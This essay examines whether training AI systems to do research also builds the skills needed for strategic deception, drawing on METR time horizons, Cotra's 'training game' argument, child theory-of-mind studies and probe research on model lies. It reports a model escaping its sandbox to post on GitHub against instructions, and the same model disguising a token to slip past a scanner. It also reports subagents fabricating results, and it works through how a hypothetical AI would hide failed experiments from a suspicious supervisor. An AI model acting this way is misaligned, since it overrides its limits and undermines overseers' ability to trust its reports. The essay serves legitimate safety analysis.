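These weaknesses would also hinder a deceptive AI. It might give up on the cover-up and report the failed batches if it changes its goal when progress gets hard, or contradict in week six what it wrote in week four if it loses details when its history is condensed. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make their papers look better. Five times, a subagent (a helper assigned part of the work by the main agent) made up or misreported results, and the main agent caught it every time.

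METR tracks how quickly AI agents are improving by measuring their 50% time horizon. It estimates how long human experts need for each task in a large collection, fits a curve to the model's chance of success on tasks of different lengths, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.

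*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 has a time horizon of about 110 minutes and that horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper attributes this growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, which is the recovery skill. METR had observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

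By May 2026, METR had estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. But METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Lower figures are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the human completion times could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Horizons also vary by type of task. In January, METR (2026) noted that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks.

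METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the title of a 2026 work by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, sums up its position. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

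OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in the company's own research work, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours by October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, as TechRadar noted in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

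Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks like METR's greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that an AI can do, because they favour well-defined tasks that a program can mark. OpenAI's figures support him about the present level, since agents doing its own work seem to succeed half the time on tasks of at most a few hours, well short of 16. But the success rates at least doubled in seven months, so today's weakness is a poor guide to next year's. Even a very long horizon would show only that a model can finish a long task someone has set, not that it can keep a goal of its own for weeks.

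### The model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company gave some of its staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. It often kept trying when it ran into a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the restricted environment that was supposed to block outside access) and then submitted its result to GitHub.

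This was disobedient, but the model does not appear to have concealed anything. It had two conflicting instructions, followed the wrong one, and put its work on a public website, where other contestants read and used it.

The other case is closer to deception. The model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them when the program ran. This hid the token from the scanner, but the model told the user in its comments that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

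The disguised token might count as deceptive under Chen and colleagues' broader definition, but the model did not create a false belief in anyone who read its comments.

Someone who believes the overlap argument could say that the model was only one step away. Leaving out a comment is easier than splitting a token. That's true, but to leave it out strategically, the model would have to work out that the user would object and that silence would prevent this. Nothing OpenAI describes shows the model doing so. On the other hand, OpenAI could only describe what it had noticed, and a model that hid its actions well would be less likely to appear among the examples. (The break-in at the AI company Hugging Face that month was a separate incident.)

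OpenAI paused access to the model and changed both its training and its monitoring. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. So some apparent rebellion may be forgetting. Better memory for goals made the model safer in this case, but a scheming model could use the same memory to keep track of its own plan.

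### Whose goal it is

The goal of a research project is easy to maintain because it usually comes from someone else, everyone involved knows it, and it ends with the project. In the Kirgis experiment, a software fault forced one agent to restart 14 times, and each time the software pointed it back to its project files so it could continue. A deceptive AI can't safely record a hidden goal in a file that its supervisor might open. It has to keep the goal somewhere else or work it out again after every restart, and ordinary research gives it no practice at either.

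Hiding the failed replication doesn't require a very unusual goal, though. The AI may want the project to succeed because the supervisor asked it to make that happen. The goal is then no secret, and the AI only has to keep it for six weeks. The AI hides only how it is pursuing the goal. Research trains most of the planning and persistence the AI would need for this kind of deception, although it may not train the AI to handle the supervisor's questions.

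Scheming requires an undisclosed goal that is the AI's own and outlasts the task. Training an AI to do research doesn't directly instill such a goal. If developers reward an AI for its results on a six-week project, they don't directly train it to pursue anything after the project ends.

Such a goal could still arise by accident. Gillen and Barnett imagine developers who penalise an AI whenever it hacks the program that checks its answers to puzzles. The AI might learn not to cheat, or it might wrongly conclude that cheating doesn't work and start cheating once it discovers the mistake. Its developers would see the same good behaviour in training either way. This shows that training can leave an AI's goals uncertain, but not that research tends to produce a schemer's goals.

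If an AI did acquire such a goal, the memory problems of current agents would offer little reassurance. Training would have built the goal into the model itself, so the AI would have it at the start of every session without any notes. It could forget its entire cover story and still have the goal that the story was meant to hide.

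## Modelling reviewers, collaborators and overseers

An AI can work around a broken furnace by planning, but to overcome a supervisor's doubts it also has to work out what the supervisor believes. Scientists need this ability too if they want other people to accept their findings. It is less clear how much of it they need, because researchers can often do without knowing what a reviewer thinks of them, whereas deceivers often need to know what their target thinks of them.

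### Orders of belief

Suppose a scientist submits a paper on a new ceramic, reads a reviewer's comments and thinks, "The reviewer doubts my control group", meaning the samples made to the old recipe. This is a first-order belief because it is about one mental state in someone else, the reviewer's doubt about the samples.

An author who notices that a reviewer has asked for the raw data twice might think, "The reviewer suspects me of hiding something." This is a second-order belief, because the author is thinking about what the reviewer thinks the author intends. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) explain the order of a belief as the number of other mental states the thinker has to represent, each inside the last. If the author only thought that the control group was too small, the order would be zero.

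Peer review mostly needs the lower orders of modelling. An author can answer a reviewer's doubt about the control group by making more control samples, which takes hardly any thought about the reviewer. A suspicion that the author is hiding results is harder to answer, because the reviewer may also distrust the new samples. But an honest author can send the reviewer the whole lab notebook without working out exactly what the reviewer suspects.

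Collaborators have to keep track of who knows what. If Ana recalibrates the furnace, she needs the first-order belief that Ben doesn't know about it. Sometimes collaborators need second-order beliefs as well. For example, Ben may not make the repeat batches because he thinks Ana plans to, and Ana can prevent the mix-up only if she realises he thinks so, which she can find out by asking him.

A simple lie requires only a first-order belief. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* defines lying as saying something one believes to be false, intending someone else to believe it. The liar has to represent what the listener will believe, but not what the listener thinks of the liar.

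A deceiver has more to keep track of when the listener becomes suspicious. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang et al., 2026) says that a deceiver works one order above the target. If the supervisor in the materials project takes Friday's summary at face value, the AI only has to predict that they will believe the effect is holding up. If the supervisor starts to wonder whether the AI leaves things out, the AI has to track that suspicion too. To catch it, the supervisor then has to ask what the AI wants them to believe, and why. This could go on forever in principle, but *AVCORP* cites behavioural models in which people mostly stop at the first or second order.

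### Rewarding a scientist for understanding its judges

An AI trained to do research might learn to read people simply because people judge its work. Ajeya Cotra made this argument in 2022 in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. She imagines a company that trains a single model, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. Some of Alex's rewards come from automatic measures, such as the score in a game, but many come from people who judge how good its work seems. She assumes the company takes only basic safety precautions, and she doesn't think events will unfold in exactly this way.

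In Cotra's story, an AI model called Alex learns a great deal about its judges because it can infer from every reward what they look for, what they fail to understand and what biases they have. Alex also reads widely, and it has to understand how developers train AI models because that is one of its research subjects. Cotra compares Alex to an English student who knows how the professor's politics affect the marking.

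The judges are sometimes wrong, and when Alex knows better, it can get more reward by telling them what they already believe. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward for lying about it. In less dramatic cases, Alex could make itself seem more hardworking, or put its effort into the parts of a job that judges notice. She concludes that training would push Alex towards "playing the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible and knowingly going against what the judges want whenever that brings more reward.

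Cotra's claim that Alex would learn to understand its judges is convincing, at least for work that people rather than instruments grade. Her claim that it would go on to mislead them is more doubtful. Suppose the AI in the materials project predicts that its supervisor won't believe a result from only five batches. It could make ten more, explain the first five better, or falsely say that it has already made ten more. The prediction is useful for all three. Cotra expects Alex to lie at least sometimes, because lying will sometimes get the highest reward.

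The company could try to make sure that lying never earns Alex more reward than honesty, by hiring more careful judges or by giving Alex chances to lie and penalising it for taking them. Cotra expects such measures to work well in everyday situations, but she thinks Alex would still have a reason to manipulate the careful judges and to work out when a chance to lie is a test. Even if the company removed every situation in which lying raises its reward, honesty would only earn as much as a strategy of lying whenever that earns more, so training would not favour honesty.

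Another objection is that honesty might be easier to learn. Alex could learn to do roughly what people want early in training, before it knows much about them. If this habit already earned nearly all the available reward, there would be little pressure to replace it. Cotra finds such arguments unpersuasive. She thinks it is dangerous to bet that training will be powerful enough to produce a world-changing scientist yet still produce good behaviour when something else predictably earns more reward. Her reply depends on how often lying would earn more, and how much more, but she gives examples rather than an estimate.

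Training could also produce misleading reports without producing strategic deception. A model might learn to write confident conclusions because they get good marks, without representing what anyone believes. Shi and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model praises a supplement because training rewarded it for agreeing with users. Cotra largely avoids this problem by assuming that Alex plans well and understands its own situation. For a weaker model, a habit that happens to please judges seems at least as likely as a plan to fool them.

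### Teaching children about beliefs

Nobody has built Alex, but experimenters can teach children about other people's beliefs and see whether they start lying. *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (Ding, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 42 three-year-olds. Each child hid a prize and could keep it if the experimenter looked in the wrong place. The researchers chose children who never lied about where the prize was, even though they lost it every time by telling the truth.

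Half the children then had lessons about mental states, including false beliefs, and the other half had lessons about the properties of physical objects. The children taught about mental states began to deceive the experimenter consistently, and the effect lasted for more than a month. Both groups lied more as they played the game again over six days, but the children taught about mental states continued to lie more than the others. The researchers argue in the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* that the children had not just memorised their lessons, because they used them to solve a social problem.

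This is good evidence that learning to understand minds helps people deceive, but not that doing research does. The lessons about physical objects are, if anything, closer to what a materials scientist learns, and they did much less to make children lie. A few lessons for three-year-olds are a poor proxy for years of research, but the experiment gives no reason to think that learning about ceramics would teach anyone to lie.

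The children also had a reason to lie before the lessons began, since they wanted the prize. The lessons seem to have given them the ability to do so.

*Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 66 children aged nine and ten, all of whom had failed to tell a polite lie when they received a disappointing gift. For four weeks, 32 of them had a weekly 40-minute session on stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, jokes and double bluffs. Their teacher asked what one character understood about another's thoughts, which is practice at reasoning about second-order beliefs. The other 34 read stories about physical events.

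The training transferred again. Two weeks after the sessions ended, the children who had discussed minds were more likely to tell a polite lie about a gift, but six months later the difference had gone.

*Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found a small positive correlation between theory of mind and lying (*r* = 0.23). Differences in theory of mind therefore account for about 5% of the differences in lying. Most studies of this kind are correlational, unlike the training experiments, so they can't show which ability helps the other.

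The link was strongest for keeping up a lie and weakest for lying unprompted. That makes sense if lying unprompted depends heavily on whether a child wants to lie, while keeping up the lie depends more on whether the child can.

Overall, Lee and Imuta found a stronger link with first-order than second-order understanding. But second-order understanding may matter more once a child has to avoid getting caught. In a common experiment, a child peeks at a hidden toy, denies it, and then has to guess what the toy is. Confidently naming the toy would expose the lie, so to avoid this the child has to think about what the experimenter will conclude the child knows. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* cites research on preschoolers in which first-order understanding predicted telling the lie and second-order understanding predicted keeping later answers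 consistent with it. It also cites a study in which preschoolers with better theory of mind were less likely to cheat in a guessing game.

Some evidence conflicts with the idea that understanding false beliefs makes children lie more. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were nearly four. Self-control predicted how their lying developed, as did understanding that people want different things and that someone may not know what the child knows, but understanding false beliefs did not. A study this size could miss a small effect. Still, the results suggest that children may not need to fully understand false beliefs to tell a simple lie, and may only need to grasp that the experimenter hasn't seen where the prize is.

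*The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior* describes a meta-analysis of 24 brain-imaging studies that linked dishonesty to mental processes people use in social interaction and to executive functions such as self-control. The studies didn't examine scientific research, so they can't show whether research and dishonesty rely on the same mental processes.

### Evidence from autism

Some research on autism suggests that difficulty with science and difficulty with deception don't always occur together. They should tend to if science and deception both depended heavily on reading other people's minds. The research compares group averages, so it can't show what a particular autistic person can do, and researchers dispute much of it.

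In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave a false-belief test to 20 autistic children, and 16 failed it. Of 14 children with Down's syndrome, 12 passed. In 1992, Beate Sodian and Frith reported that autistic children could stop a rival from getting a treat by locking the box, but had more difficulty doing it by lying about the box, which works by changing what the rival believes.

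Science seems to attract people with more autistic traits. Baron-Cohen and colleagues gave 840 Cambridge students a questionnaire about these traits and reported in 2001 that science students scored higher on average than students of the humanities or social sciences.

The combined evidence is weak. The children in the deception experiments and the students at Cambridge were different people, and most of the students were not autistic. Choosing a science degree is not the same as being good at open-ended research. Human scientists also work in groups, so someone who finds reviewers hard to understand can ask a co-author what the reviewers meant.

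Critics also dispute the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind. Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau argued in 2019 that the evidence does not support it, partly because many of the original results have failed to replicate. The sociologist Damian Milton argues that misunderstanding goes both ways, since non-autistic people are often bad at understanding autistic people.

Annie Li, Elizabeth Kelley and colleagues found in 2011 that autistic children, like other children, lied to hide a broken rule and to be polite. They had more trouble keeping their later statements consistent with the lie, and their scores on false-belief tests did not predict how well they lied. If people can be skilled at science without being equally skilled at deception, their difficulty is probably in keeping up a lie rather than telling one.

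### Language models

Language models are trained on far more text about people than any child has read, so they might understand minds without any practice at research. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) review the mixed evidence for this in *Understanding Large Language Models*. In one study, OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief stories as six-year-olds do. But the psychologist Tomer Ullman found that small changes to such stories could make its predecessor, GPT-3.5, answer wrongly. In one story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model failed to infer that the person would know what was inside.

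Other researchers later found that many of these errors disappear if the story states what the change means, for example that the person can see the popcorn. The models may have understood beliefs well enough but failed to infer from the description of the bag what the person could see.

De Haan and colleagues asked whether reasoning models do better. These models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them with rewards for answers that a program can check, and the gains are clearest in mathematics and programming. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude with its reasoning switched on and off, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok 3 mini.

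All of the models scored almost perfectly on the standard false-belief stories, including second-order versions. They differed more on 14 new questions that the researchers had altered in the way Ullman did. Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning and 7 without. All of the models failed on a story in which someone moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while its owner is out. They predicted that the owner would look on the chest, although anyone who walked into the room would see the flower on the suitcase.

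The researchers concluded that reasoning makes models more reliable at using an ability they already have. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude said Jake would believe the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself.

They also looked at older scores from a benchmark that asks about both false and true beliefs. In a true-belief question, the character knows where the object is. A model that assumed everyone was mistaken would get every false-belief question right and every true-belief question wrong.

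| Model | Reasoning model | False-belief questions correct (%) | True-belief questions correct (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 100.0 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| o1, high effort | Yes | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

The reasoning models' averages are only 5 to 14 points higher than GPT-4o's. Their lead is much larger in the false-belief column, but much of it comes from predicting too readily that people are mistaken. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may not have this problem.

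This kind of error would hurt a deceptive AI more than an honest one. An honest AI that wrongly thinks the supervisor hasn't seen the failed batches tells them something they already know, while a deceptive AI that makes the same mistake tells a lie that the supervisor can recognise immediately.

So the improvement looks more like better general reasoning than a new understanding of minds. This still gives the overlap argument some support, because if learning to reason about mathematics makes a model better at using what it knows about people, learning to do research might too. But comparing Claude with its reasoning on and off shows the benefit of thinking before answering, not of a particular kind of training. De Haan and colleagues suggest comparing reasoning models with the models they started from, such as R1 with DeepSeek's V3. That would be a much better test of transfer.

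Saad and colleagues found that training specifically in reasoning about other minds can also help. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on AI-written games of Avalon, in which three loyal players try to identify two hidden traitors. The training data included an investigator's reasoning about what each player believed and what the likely traitors wanted others to believe. On 25 new games, the best version of the trained model identified traitors better than GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and about as well as Claude Opus 5.5.

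The small model beat three of the strongest models available, which suggests that general reasoning isn't enough for this task. But the test games came from the same process as the training games, so the small model may partly have learned what those games look like. The trained versions still beat the untrained one on 20 games between humans. The experiment didn't test whether learning to catch deceivers made the models better at deceiving.

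Short stories also leave out most of what makes deception hard, since a character in a story never changes their mind about the model. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition in which 944 AI agents from 76 teams played four games against each other. One of them, Secret Mafia, requires some players to hide who they are over many turns. Some agents broke the rules so often that an agent could rank highly by surviving other agents' mistakes, so the rankings are weak evidence of which agents were good at deceiving.

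### A colleague and a suspicious overseer

Colleagues who want the truth help others understand what they think. A reviewer writes that the control group looks too small, and a collaborator says that he doesn't follow the third graph. If the author misreads them, they usually say so, and the author has to revise again. An AI that does research with people therefore gets many chances to predict what someone believes and find out whether it was right.

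A suspicious overseer has reasons not to help in this way. The supervisor in the materials project might open the raw data without mentioning it, or ask about the repeat batches after reading the results. The AI may not find out that it misjudged the supervisor until the project is stopped. It would have to learn from much less information, and one mistake could expose it.

When the honest AI can't tell what the supervisor thinks, it can also include all the batches and let the supervisor decide which ones matter. The deceptive AI can't do this, because it has to decide what to leave out, and that depends on what the supervisor already knows and suspects. Researchers do benefit from anticipating doubts, and they sometimes have to satisfy a reviewer who suspects them of choosing only their best results, but an honest author can get through years of peer review without learning exactly how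 much a reviewer suspects.

The AI doesn't need this extra skill if nobody suspects it. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* notes that people are generally poor at detecting deception, and cites a theory that they assume by default that others are telling the truth. If a supervisor makes that assumption about an AI, the first-order understanding that the AI picked up from ordinary research may be enough to deceive them.

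## Holding rival hypotheses and keeping up a false picture of oneself

When the fresh batches fail, the AI in the materials project has to consider several explanations, most of which will turn out to be wrong. If it hides the failure, it also has to keep track of what the supervisor believes about the project separately from what it believes itself. Both tasks require it to reason with ideas it doesn't accept, so a model that is good at managing hypotheses might also be good at maintaining a cover story.

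### Several explanations at once

In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned that scientists who have only one explanation grow fond of it, as parents do of a child. Without meaning to, they collect the facts that support it and neglect the rest, until the explanation becomes what he called a "ruling theory". His remedy was to think of every reasonable explanation at the start and develop them all, so that none becomes the favourite.

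Chamberlin's example was the basins of the Great Lakes, which geologists variously attributed to old river valleys, digging by glaciers and a sinking of the Earth's crust. He thought all three had contributed, and that the problem was to work out how much each had done. He claimed that years of holding rival hypotheses produce a habit of "parallel or complex thought", in which a person sees something from several standpoints at once. The drawback is that nobody can put more than one line of thought into words at a time, so people who think this way tend to say little.

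The biophysicist John Platt built on Chamberlin's method in *Strong Inference* (1964). He thought fields like molecular biology moved much faster than others mainly because their scientists worked by elimination. They listed the possible explanations, designed an experiment whose results would rule out at least one, ran it, and repeated this with the explanations that remained. For example, once James Watson and Francis Crick had proposed that DNA has two strands, biologists could ask whether the strands separate when a cell divides, and Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl showed that they do.

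*Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?* notes that critics have accused Platt of idealising his favourite fields and getting some of the history and philosophy of science wrong. But his steps are still a fair description of what a careful researcher tries to do.

Most results only make an explanation more or less likely. Suppose the AI has three explanations for the failed batches. The original improvement may have been a fluke, the new powder may be damp, or the furnace may have run too cool. Under the microscope, the new samples have unusually large pores. Damp powder often causes large pores, and a cool furnace sometimes does. If the original improvement was a fluke, there is no particular reason to expect them.

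| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of large pores if true | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first result was a fluke | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| The powder is damp | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| The furnace ran too cool | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The AI uses Bayes' theorem. It multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of seeing the pores if that explanation is true, then divides each product by their sum, 0.29, to get the new probabilities.

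The fluke was the favourite and is now the least likely explanation. Platt would still want an experiment that eliminates something, such as drying some of the powder and firing it at the same furnace setting. If the samples then conduct well, the AI can more or less discard the other two explanations. (The sum assumes that exactly one explanation is true. Chamberlin might have pointed out that the powder could be damp and the furnace cool.)

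### Supposing without believing

To predict that damp powder would leave pores, the AI has to reason as if the powder were damp without concluding that it is. Toddlers do something similar when they pretend, and the psychologist Alan Leslie tried to explain how in *Pretense and Representation* (1987).

Leslie was puzzled that pretending doesn't confuse children. If a child who pretends that a banana is a telephone stored that idea among her ordinary beliefs, her concept of a telephone would soon include bananas. He proposed that the mind copies an ordinary belief into something like quotation marks, a process he called decoupling. The child can then change the copy while the original belief stays the same.

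Children can also draw conclusions inside a pretence. A child who pretends that an empty cup contains tea can turn it over and pretend that the table is wet. She uses what she knows about real liquids, but she doesn't expect the table to feel wet. Leslie distinguished pretending from acting on a mistake. Someone who jumps up because they mistakenly think they see a spider also acts as if something false were true, but a pretender knows the real situation while pretending.

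A deceptive AI likewise has to work out what would follow if its cover story were true. If the story is that every batch worked, the AI has to use ordinary facts about powder and furnaces to infer how much powder would be left and what the furnace log would contain. It also has to remember that the story is false, or it won't know what to hide.

Leslie also thought that decoupling helps children understand other minds. "John believes the cat is white" doesn't imply that the cat is white, just as pretending that a cup is full doesn't imply that it is. In his theory, a child represents belief and pretense in the same form, with a person, an attitude and a quoted idea. If he is right, people use the same mechanism to suppose that the powder is damp and to keep track of what a supervisor wrongly believes.

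That would be a shared mechanism, at least in humans. But psychologists and philosophers have disputed the theory, as Friedman and Leslie (2007) acknowledge. A child might be able to keep a pretend tea party separate from real life without having a concept of pretending. Even if the theory is right about toddlers, it wouldn't explain how a language model keeps pretense separate from reality.

### An odd entry in the log

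The deceptive AI has to keep track of the facts, what the supervisor believes about them, and how much the supervisor trusts it. That trust can change whenever the supervisor notices something.

Suppose the supervisor is 95% sure that the AI is honest, then sees in the furnace log that the furnace ran on a Tuesday when no report mentions a batch. The supervisor thinks an honest AI would leave such a gap 2% of the time and a dishonest one 50% of the time. The probability that the AI is honest is then

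(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.019 / 0.044 ≈ 0.43.

After seeing one log entry, the supervisor considers a previously trusted assistant more likely dishonest than not. If the supervisor finds a second, unrelated gap of the same kind, trust falls to about 0.03. The AI has to anticipate all this before the supervisor looks at the log, and it can only guess at the probabilities the supervisor will use.

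The arithmetic is the same as for the pores. The AI could apply Chamberlin's method to the supervisor, who may not have opened the log, may have seen the entry and thought nothing of it, or may be quietly checking. An AI that favored the most comfortable explanation too much would be easier to catch. Good deceivers need to judge impartially what other people suspect, and research is good training for that.

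But testing a hypothesis about a supervisor is riskier than testing one about powder. The AI can dry some powder to find out whether it was damp, but asking the supervisor whether they have looked at the furnace log may give them a reason to look.

The deceiver also wants a particular answer. Suppose the AI had mentioned beforehand that it would run the furnace empty to test it. The supervisor might then think that an honest AI would produce the strange entry 30% of the time, and trust would fall only to 0.92. The AI would have protected the picture it wants by changing what the evidence seems to mean. A researcher who explained away every awkward pore like this would end up with a ruling theory. Keller and Eisenmann note that a deceiver makes someone else's wrong belief a sub-goal of their own plan. Diagnosing a failed batch doesn't require anyone to be wrong.

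The picture the AI is protecting is also a picture of itself, so its explanation of the log entry gives the supervisor something else to judge it by, whereas an explanation of the pores doesn't change the ceramic. An excuse that sounds too convenient may lower trust further. Whatever excuse it gives, the AI then has to keep its later statements consistent with both the excuse and the original lie.

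### Devil's advocates, placebos and novels

A researcher drops hypotheses that the evidence rules out, while a deceiver protects a false picture of themselves from contrary evidence. Some of what researchers and writers do doesn't fit this contrast neatly.

A devil's advocate also defends a fixed position. She might argue skillfully that the first result was a fluke, whatever the data show. This gives her practice at defending a claim she doesn't believe, which would be useful to a liar. But her colleagues know she is playing a part, so she gets no practice at hiding what she really thinks.

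In a thought experiment, a scientist may assume a false idea in order to show that it is false. Galileo supposed that heavy stones fall faster than light ones, then imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone and so should fall faster, which is a contradiction. Galileo had to decouple the supposition from his own beliefs, but he didn't have to protect it from being exposed as false, as someone keeping up a false picture of themselves does.

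Blinded trials come closer to deception. Doctors give some patients a placebo and have to anticipate what the patients might work out, since a dummy pill that tastes different could reveal who received the drug. But the patients have agreed not to know, and researchers keep them ignorant to find out whether the drug works. In a double-blind trial, the doctors who meet the patients don't know who received the drug either, so they don't have to conceal it. This removes much of the need for skill at deception.

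Some psychologists give their participants a false cover story so that they won't guess what the experiment is about. This is strategic deception, and doing such research trains it directly. An AI that studies ceramics doesn't get this practice, because its experiments have no participants to deceive.

Writing fiction requires even more of the tracking needed to maintain a deception than science does, so it may be better practice for keeping a false story straight. A novelist may keep an invented world consistent for 400 pages, remember what each character knows, and write a narrator who lies about himself. Readers know it's a novel, though, so a slip is embarrassing but doesn't expose the author as a liar.

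Language models learn from a great deal of fiction, so a model might be able to maintain a cover story before it can do any research. This possibility weakens the overlap argument, because the model's ability to deceive would then depend little on its ability to do science, even if both require it to keep track of conflicting accounts without mixing them up.

### What models represent when they say something false

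Researchers often use probes to find out whether language models keep such pictures separate. A probe is a simple program trained to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations, which are the numbers inside the model as it processes a text.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that probes can read the beliefs of different characters from a model's activations. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenters gave two small models stories in which a character has a false belief, and could read what was true in the story separately from what the character believed. The models' representation of the facts was fairly stable, but rewording that should have made no difference could disturb their representation of the character's belief. Larger models represented beliefs more reliably.

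*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar results for a model that processes video. Probes could accurately decode the main character's belief from many of the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the input.

The deceptive AI needs this kind of bookkeeping because it has to remember both that the batches failed and that the supervisor believes they worked. It also has to represent how far the supervisor trusts it, which these experiments didn't test because the character in a story has no beliefs about the model.

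A liar also has to know the truth. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that current AI systems don't know the truth and so can't lie. On this view, a model outputs whatever its design and data dictate.

Experiments in which models are told to give false answers make this hard to accept in full. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as true or false. On the simplest statements, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was right about 97% of the time when given a neutral instruction and about 10% of the time when told to be deceptive. A model with no information about the right answer would be right about half the time, so Llama must have been using such information to be wrong this often. Mistral 7B, however, was still right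 92% of the time when told to deceive.

Long and colleagues also trained probes on two of the models, and could predict the model's answer from activations in the middle layers whether or not it was lying. They infer that the model keeps the facts and switches the answer late. The probes are weak evidence for this because they predicted the answer the model had been told to give, which was the false one when the model was instructed to deceive. The largest differences between honest and deceptive processing were also in the early and middle layers, which fits poorly with a late switch. Long and colleagues accept that the probes don't prove what causes the false answers.

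Role-play offers a more natural test. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have endorsed claims now known to be false, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. The researchers used probes to score the claims on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 is typical of true ones. They also asked the model whether it was sure, and recorded how often it stood by the claim.

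They compared ordinary role-play training with a more thorough kind of character training and with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes it misbehave much more widely. For the misaligned model, they used a different set of false claims, including denials of historical atrocities. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Shift in score towards "true" | Stood by false claims when challenged |
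|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.05 | 14% |
| Thorough character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 (claims about historical evils) | 56% |

After ordinary role-play training, the model spoke as Darwin but still represented his mistakes much as it had before. When challenged, it usually backed down, often while staying in character. This closely resembles Leslie's quotation marks. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, seems to have changed what the model represented as true. If so, some of the misaligned model's false statements are closer to errors than to lies, because a deceiver has to keep track of the truth.

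The thoroughly trained characters stood by false claims slightly more often than the misaligned model did, although their scores shifted less than half as much. A model can apparently defend a claim firmly without fully representing it as true.

Sturgeon and colleagues warn, though, that the probes may be measuring how plausible or coherent a statement sounds rather than whether the model believes it. Even after ordinary role-play training, the historical mistakes scored 0.43, nearly halfway to "true", perhaps because a claim about the aether sounds more sensible than most false statements.

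Models may also represent falsehoods about themselves. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal, one falsely and one truthfully, and their probe could tell them apart almost perfectly. They had trained the probe mainly on falsehoods that contradicted something earlier in the conversation, which suggests that models represent lies about themselves and lies about other things in partly similar ways.

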